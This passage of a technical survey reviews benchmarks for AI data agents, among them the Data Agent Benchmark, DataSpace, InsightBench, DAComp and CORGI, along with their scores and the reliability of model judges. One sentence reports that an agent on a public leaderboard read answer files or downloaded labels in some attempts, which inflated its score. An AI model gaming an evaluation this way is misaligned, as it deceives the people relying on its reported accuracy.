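The hand-built setups took about 160 hours to build and scored near the bottom. Agents scored 84% when given the metrics as SQL and 75% when given the same metrics in English, and the whole difference came from questions that needed a join. Given an English rule such as "count each account once", the agent still has to work out how to do that in SQL.

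The comparison is convincing for this one company. A gap of 51 points on 107 questions is far too large to be chance, and because the model stayed the same, the context must have caused it. The 83% is harder to generalize to other companies, because this company's analysts had left a long record of good queries. A firm with few analysts, or with analysts who define revenue differently, would have less to draw on.

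The questions also came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts, which also fill a query log. The log may therefore have contained queries that answered some of the test questions almost word for word, unless the team removed them. Such queries would still be useful in daily work, where people ask the same things repeatedly, but the test would overstate how well the agent handles new questions.

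Akgül and colleagues provide some separate supporting evidence from Amazon. They recorded which tables analysts had used together in about 500,000 past queries, and had a model infer from those queries what each table was for. Their system could then connect "approved time-off requests" to a table with a name like `f_pto_agg`. Two data engineers compared its queries with those of a system that searched for similarly worded table descriptions. They preferred the new system's queries in 70% of cases and the other system's in 10%. The test had only 35 questions, 25 of which came from a language model.

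#### Learning from an agent's own mistakes

*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the errors an agent makes. In its running example, a table of purchases has a `brand` column that is mostly empty, while the `name` column reliably starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". An agent asked about Nike sales naturally filters on `brand` and misses most of those sales. A description stating that both columns contain brands wouldn't help, because the agent still wouldn't know which one to trust.

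Their method, TK-Boost, corrects the mistake in four steps:

1. The agent answers a few questions for which someone has already written a correct query.
2. TK-Boost compares the two queries, explores the data and works out what the agent misunderstood.
3. It writes a short correction, such as "filter on `name`, not `brand`", and records when this applies, in this case to queries that filter the purchases table by brand.
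4. When the agent later drafts a query about Polo products, TK-Boost matches the draft to the correction and tells the agent to revise it.

The conditions in step 3 keep advice out of queries where it is irrelevant. An agent that was only shown its past attempts repeated the old mistakes. TK-Boost raised the accuracy of existing agents by up to 16.9% on Spider 2.0 and up to 13.7% on BIRD.

These are best cases, and the method needs correct queries for the database it will be used on. On a benchmark, those are the reference queries, so some corrections could teach an agent the annotators' mistakes instead of facts about the data.

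### Testing the agent or testing the documentation

Supplying definitions changes what a score measures. On BIRD, every system receives the same definitions, so differences between scores reflect how well each system applies them. Sikaria's runs gave one agent different definitions, so differences between those scores reflect the definitions. When a company reports one accuracy figure for its own agent running on its own documentation, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A benchmark that supplies all the definitions also doesn't test the work of finding them, which may be most of the job.

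Sikaria found that context mattered more than the model. An open-weight model that had started 8 points behind finished ahead when given past queries. dbt Labs' *Building a better data agent benchmark* describes a similar finding from the development of the company's own test, ADE-bench. The company had set out to rank models but concluded that the biggest gains would come from better context. Both companies work with the descriptions and definitions that agents depend on, so they stand to benefit from this conclusion.

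ClickHouse, a database company, tested 28 models on the same data, a synthetic reconstruction of its warehouse, using 201 real questions that its staff had asked its internal analytics agent. A full run cost $52 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was 11 percentage points less accurate. That accuracy gap is substantial but much smaller than the 51 points that separated the best and worst context in Sikaria's test.

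Hex, which sells analytics software, released a benchmark called DataBench because it thought public scores of around 90% were misleading. Hex says that in a real warehouse, each question has many plausible but slightly wrong answers, and no automatic check can distinguish them from the correct one.

Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing rivals like Databricks are* that OpenAI launched a data agent for businesses on 10 September 2026 without publishing any benchmark of its accuracy. Its competitor Databricks published results the same week, but they cover the answer quality and speed of an agent that retrieves information, not the accuracy of SQL queries.

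## Answering questions across several databases, files and free text

Suppose the shop moves its orders into new software and leaves its customer list where it was. The customer list stores Ana as `cid_1`, but the new software records her orders under `cref_1`. The new software also has no `status` column, so the staff type a note when something goes wrong. The note on order 103 reads "Chloe brought it back, gave her the 60".

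The answer to "How much has each customer paid us?" is still the same four totals. To get them, an agent has to query two databases, recognise that `cid_1` and `cref_1` refer to the same person, and understand from the note that the shop kept nothing from order 103. If it searches the notes for the word "refund", it finds no matches and reports 80 for Chloe instead of 20.

Benchmarks with one database per question, such as BIRD, leave out most of this work. The Data Agent Benchmark focuses almost entirely on it. Ma and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2026 with 54 questions and later expanded it to 104.

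### What companies ask their data agents

Ma and colleagues worked with Hasura, which makes the commercial data agent PromptQL. Hasura staff interviewed customers in technology, finance, food services, online retail, subscription software and healthcare. They collected the questions people asked their agents, descriptions of the databases, and the steps an analyst would take to answer each example by hand.

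One customer, a maker of project-management software, kept its data in five places, including two PostgreSQL databases, a MongoDB database of invoices and the sales system Salesforce. To find which Salesforce accounts were already customers, an analyst would strip endings such as "Inc" and compare the names in lower case, but that still wouldn't match "IBM" with "International Business Machines". To find which software versions caused the most complaints, the analyst would first have to extract version numbers from the text of support tickets.

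From such cases Ma and colleagues took four properties to build into their questions:

| Property | What the agent has to do | Share of the 104 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Several databases | Combine data from at least two | 100% |
| Mismatched keys | Match identifiers that different tables write differently | 73% |
| Values buried in text | Extract a fact from free text before counting or filtering | 84% |
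| Domain knowledge | Know something the data doesn't state, such as that stock volatility needs prices adjusted for splits and dividends | 62% |

All the companies in the study were customers of one vendor whose product connects scattered systems, so they probably had more scattered data than most companies. The study is good evidence that these problems occur in practice, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

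### Corrupting clean data on purpose

The customers' data was private, so Ma and colleagues took public datasets and added the same faults to them. They prepared the book-review dataset in five steps:

1. They started with two clean tables, one of books sold on Amazon and one of reviews, which shared a book number.
2. They deleted the columns for publisher and publication date, and used a language model to write the same facts into sentences in a new `details` column.
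3. They gave the book number a different prefix in each table, so that 123 became `bid_123` in one and `bref_123` in the other.
4. They put the books in PostgreSQL and the reviews in SQLite.
5. They wrote a description of both databases and a separate file of hints, one of which explains that the two keys refer to the same books despite their formats.

One question asks for the English-language books in the "Literature & Fiction" category with an average rating of exactly 5.0. An agent can select the books in PostgreSQL whose category fits and whose `details` text mentions English. It then changes each `bid_` to `bref_` to find the matching reviews in SQLite, and keeps the books whose ratings average 5.0. The researchers started from clean tables and could compute the right answer from the original columns, so the answer key depends less than BIRD's on how an annotator reads messy data.

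A search for "English" works on every row of the book table. Other datasets require the agent to interpret each row separately, such as by working out from a conversation what a sales lead wants. The other datasets also use DuckDB and MongoDB, which has its own query language instead of SQL. One dataset has 2,754 tables, and another has its data in six databases.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are tidier than real ones. Once an agent notices the `bid_` prefix, it has solved the problem for the whole table. But a company that has merged two sales systems may have several numbering schemes and duplicate customers.

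### The marking scripts

Members of the team independently reviewed each question and tested its marking script. If a question's wording caused disagreement, they rewrote it and had another author solve the new version, repeating this until the meaning was clear. If a script rejected a valid answer, they loosened it, for example to allow small differences in spelling.

The scripts are known to pass replies that contain wrong answers alongside the right one, which matters most for questions that ask for a list. If three books have a perfect rating, an agent that named those three and ten others could pass.

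### Results on the 104 questions

Ma and colleagues measured pass@*k*, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where *n* is the number of attempts made (five per question), *c* is the number that were right, and C(*a*, *b*) counts the ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. For a question that an agent answered correctly in two attempts out of five, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass@5 is 1. The overall score averages the questions within each dataset and then the 17 datasets, so a dataset with two questions counts as much as one with thirteen.

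GPT-5.5, the best agent, reached 57% on a first try. The table shows pass@1 for a selection of datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Stock indexes | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| Films | 62% | 38% | 76% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Patents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 17 datasets | 57% | 52% | 48% |
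| Total cost | $484 | $294 | $705 |

No agent's pass@5 exceeded 70%, so even the best agent failed all five attempts on roughly three in ten questions. Another 13 points of the gap between 57% and 100% come from questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. Someone who asks such a question once can't tell whether the attempt succeeded.

The vulnerability records were the most expensive part for every agent. They contain 95 MB of free text, and the agents read much of it into the model's context to clean it. In the patent records, dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents tried to extract them with regular expressions, but none covered every form. On another dataset, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and labelled female patients as male. A language model can read a date in any of these forms, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6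 called one to extract text, and only on a dataset of news articles.

### Descriptions and hints made little difference

In the main test, the agents received the database descriptions and the hints. Ma and colleagues repeated the test without the hints, and then without either. The table shows the change in pass@1 in percentage points.

| Agent | Without hints | Without hints or descriptions |
|---|---|---|
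| GPT-5.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2 | −5 |

Without descriptions, the agents made three to nine more tool calls per attempt to explore the tables. This exploration nearly made up for the missing documentation.

Hints could also mislead, because each hint file covered a whole dataset. On one question about customer records, an agent found the right answer, then read a hint about corrupted keys that applied to other questions. It concluded that it must have made a mistake and changed its answer. On a dataset of US government spending, the hints helped: agents that received them checked a corrupted column row by row, while agents without them never noticed the corruption.

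These effects are small compared with Sikaria's result, in which better context raised an agent's accuracy by 51 points, but the two tests supplied different information. An agent can find a table's columns or a mismatched prefix by looking at the data, but it can't learn that way that a marketing team excludes people who registered for a conference and never came.

### Where the wrong answers came from

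Two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts on the book-review questions and defined a set of failure types. GPT-5 then used these types to label 196 failed attempts, one for each question that an agent got wrong, and GPT-5.4 repeated the labeling. The table covers the attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

| Type of failure | Example | Share, GPT-5 | Share, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | A search pattern for a book's publication year matches part of its ISBN | 57% | 44% |
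| Wrong plan | The agent averages each book's average rating when it should average the reviews | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | The agent looks for a book's language in `description` when it is in `details` | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | The agent refuses without using a tool | 1% | 1% |

The mistake in the second example is easy to miss. If one book has one 5-star review and another has nine 3-star reviews, the average of the two book averages is 4, but the average of the ten reviews is 3.2. An agent that plans to average the book averages will get the wrong answer even if its code has no bugs.

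Ma and colleagues attribute 90% of wrong answers to errors in planning or implementation. The combined share is 88% in GPT-5's labels and 86% in GPT-5.4's, so it is fairly reliable, but the split between planning and implementation is not. One of the researchers labeled 30 attempts by hand and agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20 and partly on three.

hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarises a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's authors, adds that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it. An agent that had planned to search the shop's notes for "refund", for example, might not reconsider when the search found nothing.

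The agents rarely chose the wrong data, partly because they had a description of every database. *DSABench* (2026) directly tests whether agents can identify the databases they need, given a request and a catalog of candidates drawn from a registry of 303 names. Of its 815 tasks, 618 need several databases together.

### Scores since then

The benchmark's public leaderboard uses the original 54 questions. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reported a score of 94.67% in September, which ranked first of 40 entries. The reference agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 55.51% on the same questions.

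Before the agent starts work, the system uses a small trained model to match columns that have the same role but different names, such as `buyer_id` and `customer_id`. It then gives the agent a limited selection of evidence that seems relevant to the question. Without this step, the same harness and model (Claude Opus 5) scored 84.13%. About 29 of the 39 points gained over the reference agent therefore came from a stronger model and a better harness, and about 10 from the new method.

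A zero on any one of the twelve datasets would have capped the average at 91.7%, so the system must also have correctly answered some of the patent questions, which all three of Ma and colleagues' agents had failed.

The 94.67% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 57%, because the five datasets that Ma and colleagues added later are harder. GPT-5.5 averaged about 63% on the twelve original datasets and 45% on the new ones. Torres and Mills sell data software and have not released their code, but they say the benchmark's rules barred access to the answers and outside validators confirmed the results.

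Such checks are necessary because entrants run their agents on their own computers, and the leaderboard's organisers, EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL, ask only for a file of answers from at least five attempts per question. esagduyu (2026), in *[Leaderboard] LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, lowered a June score from 58.0% to 50.5% after finding that the agent had read answer files or downloaded labels in 18 of 270 attempts.

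### Four other benchmarks

Other benchmarks also test work across several sources, but they use different kinds of data and mark answers more or less strictly. DABstep, from the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face, has about 450 questions that require an agent to cross-reference documents and tables. KramaBench has 104 tasks over data lakes, which are large collections of raw files. *DataSpace* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), introduced in August, gives an agent a folder of mixed files for each question. ELT-Bench tests an earlier stage, in which an agent extracts data from its sources, loads it into a warehouse and transforms it into usable tables. *kRAIG* (2026) presents an agent for this work that did significantly better than established agents at all three stages.

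| Benchmark | Source of data | Tools | Expected output | Marking | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | Public datasets, split and corrupted | Database queries and code, no internet | An answer in free text | A script for each question | 94.67% on the original 54 questions (September 2026) |
| DABstep | Documents and lookup tables | The entrant's choice | A few words, a number or a short list | Nearly exact match with one answer | 94.44% on easy and 50.79% on hard questions (September 2026) |
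| KramaBench | Files and documents in data lakes | Code that processes the files | The result of a data pipeline | Partly by a model judge | – |
| DataSpace | Finance and hospital databases, converted into mixed files | File, SQL, code, document and video tools | A complete table | Exact match of the whole table | 66.34% (August 2026) |
| ELT-Bench | Source systems that feed a warehouse | Tools for building pipelines | A working pipeline | Separate results for loading and transformation | *kRAIG*'s gains over earlier agents (March 2026) |

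The DABstep scores belong to a system that Luo and colleagues built on the open model Qwen3. They compared it mostly with leaderboard entries that use 2025 models, so newer entries may well have passed it. The comparison is more useful for showing the gap between easy and hard questions. A simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82% on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones, which need rules and facts from several documents at once. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the organisers used to validate entries that reached the top ten. They have stopped taking validation requests because a second version is due, so new scores on the open board are not checked.

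#### How DataSpace turns a query into a folder

Li and colleagues built DataSpace's 410 tasks from older text-to-SQL items, each with a question, a database and a reference query. Their software samples rows from the database, keeps the ones that the query needs, and reruns the query to get a new answer. It then writes the tables out as spreadsheet-style files, small databases, or reports with a median length of 22 pages. For 189 tasks it also makes a short video, which may contain a condition that the question no longer states. In the shop example, the orders might appear as paragraphs in a report, and a video might explain that only paid orders count. Many tasks also mix Chinese and English. The median task has 20 files, most of which the agent doesn't need.

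Two reviewers from a panel of 11 experts solved each task before seeing its answer. They fixed tasks they disagreed on and removed those they couldn't settle.

The marking is much stricter than the Data Agent Benchmark's. Column names and column order don't matter, but one missing or extra row or column fails the whole answer. With the same harness, Grok 4.5 scored 66.34%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.63% and Claude Sonnet 5 32.93%. MiMo-V2.5's score ranged from 30.98% to 46.34% across five harnesses. All six models tested scored 10 to 20 points lower on tasks that needed a join, and 2 to 14 points lower on tasks that combined several kinds of file.

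Li and colleagues examined 136 of Grok 4.5's failures. Only three came from choosing the wrong source, which supports Ma and colleagues' finding that agents usually locate the right data. In 60 cases the agent already had the result it needed but added or left out columns when it wrote the final table. If all 60 had counted as right, its score would have been 81%. Whether they should count depends on the use, since a person can ignore an extra column but a program that reads the table may not be able to.

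### Why the questions have only one answer

Ma and colleagues' benchmark leaves out one of the four themes from their interviews, open-ended questions. Customers asked, for example, what they should do to improve their support process, or what their best support agents did that weaker ones didn't. To answer such questions, a data agent has to decide which measures matter, look for patterns and recommend something.

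A question such as "Why are my sales going down?" is hard to mark with a script. Asked about the shop's fall in sales in April, one analyst might answer that the average order shrank and another that Ben stopped buying, and the records support both answers. A script that stored only the first answer would reject the second, while a script that accepted any true statement about April would pass trivial ones. Ma and colleagues therefore kept only questions with one fixed answer.

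The rule also changes the questions that remain. One question is about which city projects have received more than $500,000. It specifies the date, which report determines a project's status, and that total funding means the sum of all amounts granted by then. A manager would probably just ask which big projects are still in design. The question's writer has already made the choices that an analyst would normally make, so a correct answer is little evidence of whether the agent could make them.

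Ma and colleagues also left out questions that require an agent to change a database, call an outside service such as email or web search, or do statistical modeling or machine learning. Customers often needed the outside services. The team left modeling and machine learning to data science benchmarks; AgenticDataBench, for example, tests recurring skills of this kind.

The last exclusion affects even questions that sound like decisions. Ma and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a sales analyst who wants to know which of last quarter's leads to follow up. The closest question in the benchmark gives the agent a lead's call transcripts and a company guide, and asks whether the lead meets the criteria for budget, authority, need and timeline. The marking script compares the reply with a stored label that doesn't depend on whether the lead ever bought anything.

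## Explanations, reports and recommendations that have no single right answer

The Data Agent Benchmark leaves out questions such as "Why are my sales going down?" because analysts can give different answers that are all correct. The shop's records support more than one explanation for the drop in sales in April, and they don't show why Ben stopped buying.

Recommendations are even harder to score, because their quality depends on what the owner wants and how customers would respond. The shop has never issued a voucher, for example, so its records can't show whether one would bring Ben back.

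Benchmark builders who include open-ended questions grade the answers against findings planted in artificial data, conclusions that experts have published, or written criteria for a good answer. In most of these benchmarks, a model judges whether a report contains the expected finding or meets the criteria.

### Marking only the table behind a chart

Some benchmark builders avoid the problem by grading only the part of an analysis that ends in a table. For *BI-AGENT and BI-BENCH*, Hu, Tok and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,000 public project files from Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard software. They chose 100 charts with a clear purpose, turned each title into a question and exported the table behind the chart as the answer. This took over 400 hours. They don't ask systems to draw the chart, because people can reasonably chart the same table in different ways.

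They also store several correct versions of some answers. For "Difference between income and expenses of all departments", a table passes with or without the separate income and expenses columns.

In BI-Bench, an agent starts from a project's raw files, which may have months as column headings or lack links between tables. The best model writing plain SQL, o4-mini, got 48.2% right. GPT-5.5 reached 59.5% in Python, and o4-mini reached 66.3% in Python with special tools for finding, reshaping and joining tables. Six leading text-to-SQL systems, which all score above 70% on BIRD or Spider 2.0-Lite, scored between 6.0% and 26.3% on BI-Bench. The benchmark therefore tests data preparation well, but when a chart shows falling sales, it has no stored explanation of why they fell.

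### Findings planted in the data

Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, made sure of the explanation by inventing the data. Their 100 datasets each have 500 invented records, modelled on the tables of the business software company ServiceNow, and contain 475 findings in total. To plant the finding that a support desk is getting slower, for example, they computed each incident's resolution time as

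time to resolve = 1 + slope × (date opened − start date of the data).

The agent receives the data and a goal, and reports whatever it finds. A model judge *M* then compares its findings *A* with the planted findings *G*:

score = (1/|*G*|) Σ<sub>*g* in *G*</sub> max<sub>*a* in *A*</sub> *M*(*g*, *a*).

Each planted finding gets the score of the closest finding the agent reported, so false or trivial findings don't lower this score. A dataset has fewer than five planted findings on average, while AgentPoirot, the team's own agent, always reports 15. A separate score compares the agent's summary with an expert's.

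In 2024, AgentPoirot with GPT-4o scored 0.60 when its goal pointed towards the planted problem and 0.40 when the goal was only to find interesting trends. Agents did best on descriptive findings, followed by diagnostic, prescriptive and predictive ones. Annotators also wrote the predictive findings, so an agent scores on them by matching the annotator's forecast.

The judge was Llama-3. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *DataSTORM*, it gave almost every pair of findings 7 out of 10, a number copied from its instructions, even when the findings clearly didn't match. Sahu and colleagues' published scores vary too much for this to have happened in all their runs, but the failure would be easy to miss in an average. With GPT-4o as judge, AgentPoirot running on GPT-5 scored 47.1% and Liu and colleagues' own system 61.9%.

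They also examined 20 planted findings that agents had only half matched, and in 45% of them the answer key was at fault. One finding, for instance, referred to printers that weren't in the data. In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) identified redundant findings and poorly conceived goals in InsightBench and built a replacement. According to a comparison of benchmarks by Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, the replacement also measures precision, which falls when an agent pads its report.

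### Finding the same culprit twice

Łabędzki and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no model judge. They simulated a supply chain in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to stores and customers. Some producers deliver bad batches of certain products. No column in the data records this, but customers then buy less and stores change their orders. An agent has to use the lost sales to identify the producer–product pairs responsible.

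Code compares the named pairs *P* with the true pairs *T* using the Jaccard index, |*P* ∩ *T*| / |*P* ∪ *T*|. If two pairs are at fault and the agent names one of them plus one that is not at fault, it scores 1/3. Unlike InsightBench's main score, the index penalises wrongly named pairs.

The team tested 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs. The average score was 0.36. Adding ready-made summary tables or a clearer prompt made little difference, but a weaker trace of the problem cut the average from 0.41 to 0.23.

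The runs also varied a lot. A business can't rely on an analyst who finds the culprit on Monday and blames someone else on Tuesday, so Łabędzki and colleagues discount the average score for instability:

business utility = mean × e<sup>−2.25 × CV<sup>0.88</sup></sup>,

where CV is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. An agent with a mean of 0.5 and a CV of 0.5 has a utility of about 0.15.

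| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.36 | – | 0.15 |

Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most of these configurations were too unreliable to explore business data unsupervised, because people would have to check every run. The strongest one shows that the task was already possible in spring 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The utility figures are less reliable than the means because their constants, 2.25 and 0.88, come from research on how people feel about losing money. The study also covers only one business problem.

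### Conclusions borrowed from experts

Planted findings are limited by the imagination of whoever plants them. Liu and colleagues instead tested systems on real data from ACLED, a non-profit that keeps a database of armed conflicts and protests. They took 20 analyses by ACLED's experts and rewrote each title as a neutral request that didn't reveal the conclusion. They also blocked access to ACLED's website and anything published after the article. A model derived criteria from each expert article, and GPT-5 graded the systems' reports against them. The researchers' own system, DataSTORM, scored 61.8%, compared with 51.2% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

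Ten people with experience in investigative reporting then compared the reports with the experts' articles, in 40 evaluations. They preferred DataSTORM's report to the expert's 47.5% of the time, and Deep Research's 30% of the time. DataSTORM nearly matched the experts in this comparison, although it missed over a third of the marks for criteria taken from their work. Marking against such criteria probably undervalues good reports that reach a different conclusion from the reference.

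### Criteria that allow several routes

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tries to list the different good answers in advance. Of its 210 tasks, 110 concern data engineering, and the other 100 are open-ended business questions that an agent must answer with a report.

For each question, at least three annotators break a good answer into requirements and smaller sub-requirements. Under each sub-requirement they list the valid ways of meeting it, called paths, with points for each step. The judge finds the path that best matches the report and marks only against that one. A question about the shop's fall in sales could have these two paths:

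| Path | What earns points |
|---|---|
| By order | Two paid orders in each month; average down from 32.50 to 25 |
| By customer | Ben down 25, Ana down 10, Chloe up 20 |

A report that took the first path would lose no points for omitting Ben. The average question has 12.7 paths and 22.4 scored items. Where a path leads to a definite number, the annotators computed it so the judge can check the report against it. To look for missing paths, they sampled reports from five models and confirmed that the listed paths covered the approaches in them.

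These criteria supply 60% of the score. For the other 40%, the judge compares the report's readability, analytical depth and charts with five baseline reports, and computes

max(0, better − worse) / 5,

where "better" and "worse" count the baselines that the report beats and loses to. A report that beats three, ties with one and loses to one gets 0.4.

GPT-5 had the highest score in the main results, 50.8 out of 100. It got 76.8 for analytical depth but only 43.8 for accuracy. The baselines were assembled from language models' output, so a high depth score means only that a report went deeper than other machine-written ones. Agents did well on questions about what happened and much worse on questions about why it happened and what to do. About 59% of failures came from code or calculation, and the rest came about equally from planning and interpretation. These models date from 2025, and current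 ones would probably score higher.

### How far judges agree with experts and each other

Lei and colleagues checked their judge against experts who had marked 300 reports on more than 7,000 criteria. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement.

| What they marked | Two experts | Judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criteria | 0.91 | 0.83 |
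| Analytical depth | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Charts | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Readability | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge agrees with experts nearly as much as they agree with each other, and both kinds of agreement are highest when a criterion is specific. Experts disagree fairly often about readability, so no judge could match all of them.

Changing the judge altered DAComp scores more than rankings. GPT-5's score ranged from 53.7 to 71.6 across five judges, but it always came first. Four of the judges ranked the other six models identically, and the fifth swapped two adjacent models. A score therefore means little unless the judge is named, but the rankings are fairly reliable.

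Evidence from other kinds of writing is more mixed. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers. Reports of high agreement with human ratings therefore need to specify who the raters were.

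LLM judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In a small test on European Court of Human Rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive an answer was (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Adding similar judges to a panel would make its verdicts steadier but not necessarily closer to an expert's.

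In some areas, experts disagree so often that an AI judge can look better than they do. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that, on pairs of AI-written research reports, a GPT-5.5 judge matched an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. The comparison used only 10 pairs of reports.

The choice of agreement statistic also matters. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four judges on humanitarian situation reports, with a required agreement of 0.7. All four passed on raw agreement, but only one passed after a correction for chance.

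An accurate score for a report's structure may reveal little about whether the report is true. *Mind2Report* (2026), a study of commercial reports, found that its structure score correlated at 0.62 with experts' ratings of quality but only 0.29 with their ratings of reliability. Its count of unsupported claims correlated much more strongly with reliability, at −0.83.

### CORGI's companies and scores

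CORGI, the benchmark introduced in *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey*, covers all four kinds of business question. Its ten simulated companies are modelled on DoorDash, Airbnb, Lululemon, Shopify and similar businesses, and have 26 tables each on average. Li and colleagues designed the schemas from public information, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fill them with data under three kinds of rule. For a vitamin subscription company, for example:

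- an operating rule offers customers a consultation if their health assessment score is below 3.0;
- a customer rule makes 35% of customers trial users and 4% of them VIPs;
- a seasonal rule raises subscriptions by 45% around New Year and lowers them by 31% in summer.

The same model drafted the questions, and the researchers reviewed them. For each question, a system writes several queries at once, software runs them, and the system writes a report from the results. The system can't correct a query that fails.

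Descriptive questions are ordinary text-to-SQL. For the other three kinds, Li and colleagues took seven dimensions from the literature on management consulting:

| Dimension | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Sound, coherent and concise argument | All three |
| Query success | Share of queries that run without an error | All three |
| Data sense | Enough information, awareness of trends, a suitable forecasting model | All three |
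| Insightfulness | Original thinking, depth of causes, realistic assumptions | All three |
| Implementability | Concrete actions and a timeline | Recommendations |
| Purpose alignment | Reachable goals, effects on staff, customers and others | Recommendations |
| Compliance | Risks, law and ethics | Recommendations |

One model call decides which dimensions apply, and a separate judge then scores each from 0 to 5, except query success, which is a percentage. The scores in the table exclude query success and are averaged across three inexpensive or older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

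| Kind of question | Queries that ran | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 67.8% | 3.17 | 3.83 |
| Predictive | 57.4% | 3.16 | 3.67 |
| Recommendation | 74.5% | 3.13 | 3.54 |

Li and colleagues conclude that performance declines steadily from explanations to recommendations, but with Gemini as judge the total decline is 0.04 points out of 5. Part of it comes from the marking scheme, which also marks recommendations on implementability, where the models averaged 2.23, their weakest result. If only structure, data sense and insightfulness count, Gemini gave recommendations an average of 3.23, higher than for the other two kinds of answer.

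The choice of judge affected scores more than the kind of question did. On average, GPT-4o scored the same answers 0.56 points higher than Gemini did. The two judges also disagreed about which system was best. On explanatory questions, Gemini ranked GPT-4o's answers first and GPT-4o ranked them last, so neither judge was simply favouring its own answers.

Li and colleagues write that their separate judges match human ratings much better than a single judge marking everything. However, their statistical test shows only that the two judging methods give different scores, and they report no correlation or agreement rate with human ratings. They have also set up a website where people choose between pairs of answers, and they plan to combine those votes with the automatic scores.

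### What a CORGI explanation can find

Li and colleagues applied each of CORGI's data rules separately. Sales rise during a simulated Black Friday, but the mix of payment methods is random and unrelated to the rise. In a real shop, a November sale might attract new customers who buy in a hurry and return more, causing refunds to jump in January. CORGI's data has no such chains of cause and effect. An analyst can discover that a season or a group of customers accounts for a change, but the data contains little else to explain.

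One of its questions is why an app store had so many downloads in March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that there were 3,006, compared with the usual 1,800 to 1,900, and that a single app called BlackMonkey accounted for 1,222 of them. Without that app, March would have been an ordinary month, so the answer identified the source of the extra downloads. It did not explain why the app was suddenly popular, and suggested looking into its marketing. GPT-4o still gave the answer 5 out of 5 for depth of causes.

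The judges see the question and the answer but not the database, so they can't check the figures. Measuring query success doesn't catch wrong figures either, because a query can run and still return one. If a report on the shop wrongly counted Chloe's refunded order, its query would run and its argument could still earn full marks.

The same weakness affects recommendations. Asked how an online seller could increase repeat purchases, GPT-4o reported that no customer had ever ordered twice, then proposed loyalty points, discounts and follow-up emails. A careful analyst would have checked the data first, because a company with no returning customers is suspicious and only 30% of the queries had run. The judge still gave the answer 5 out of 5 for adequate information and 5 out of 5 for actionable advice.

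### Forecasts marked before the outcome

None of the seven dimensions compares a forecast with what happened. In one example, the task is to predict a clothing company's return rate for the next holiday season. GPT-4o found that customers had returned 44 of 382 orders in the previous season, or 11.52%, and predicted 11% to 12%. The judge gave 5 for the soundness of the argument, 5 for its logic, 3 for awareness of trends and 0 for the choice of forecasting model.

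These marks would be the same whether the return rate turned out to be 12% or 25%. A system could raise its score by describing a more elaborate forecasting method, even if that method made its predictions worse. Because the company is simulated, Li and colleagues could also have generated the next season's data, hidden it from the systems, and measured each forecast's error.

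## Turning a question about the future into a defined prediction task

CORGI's judges scored a forecast of a clothing company's return rate without comparing it with the actual rate. That comparison requires deciding which records the forecaster may use and which outcome counts, and people rarely specify either in their questions. If the company's owner asks "Which customers will stop buying?", nobody can score the answer until she defines "stop" and "customer" and decides how long to wait before checking.

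### The shop question worked through

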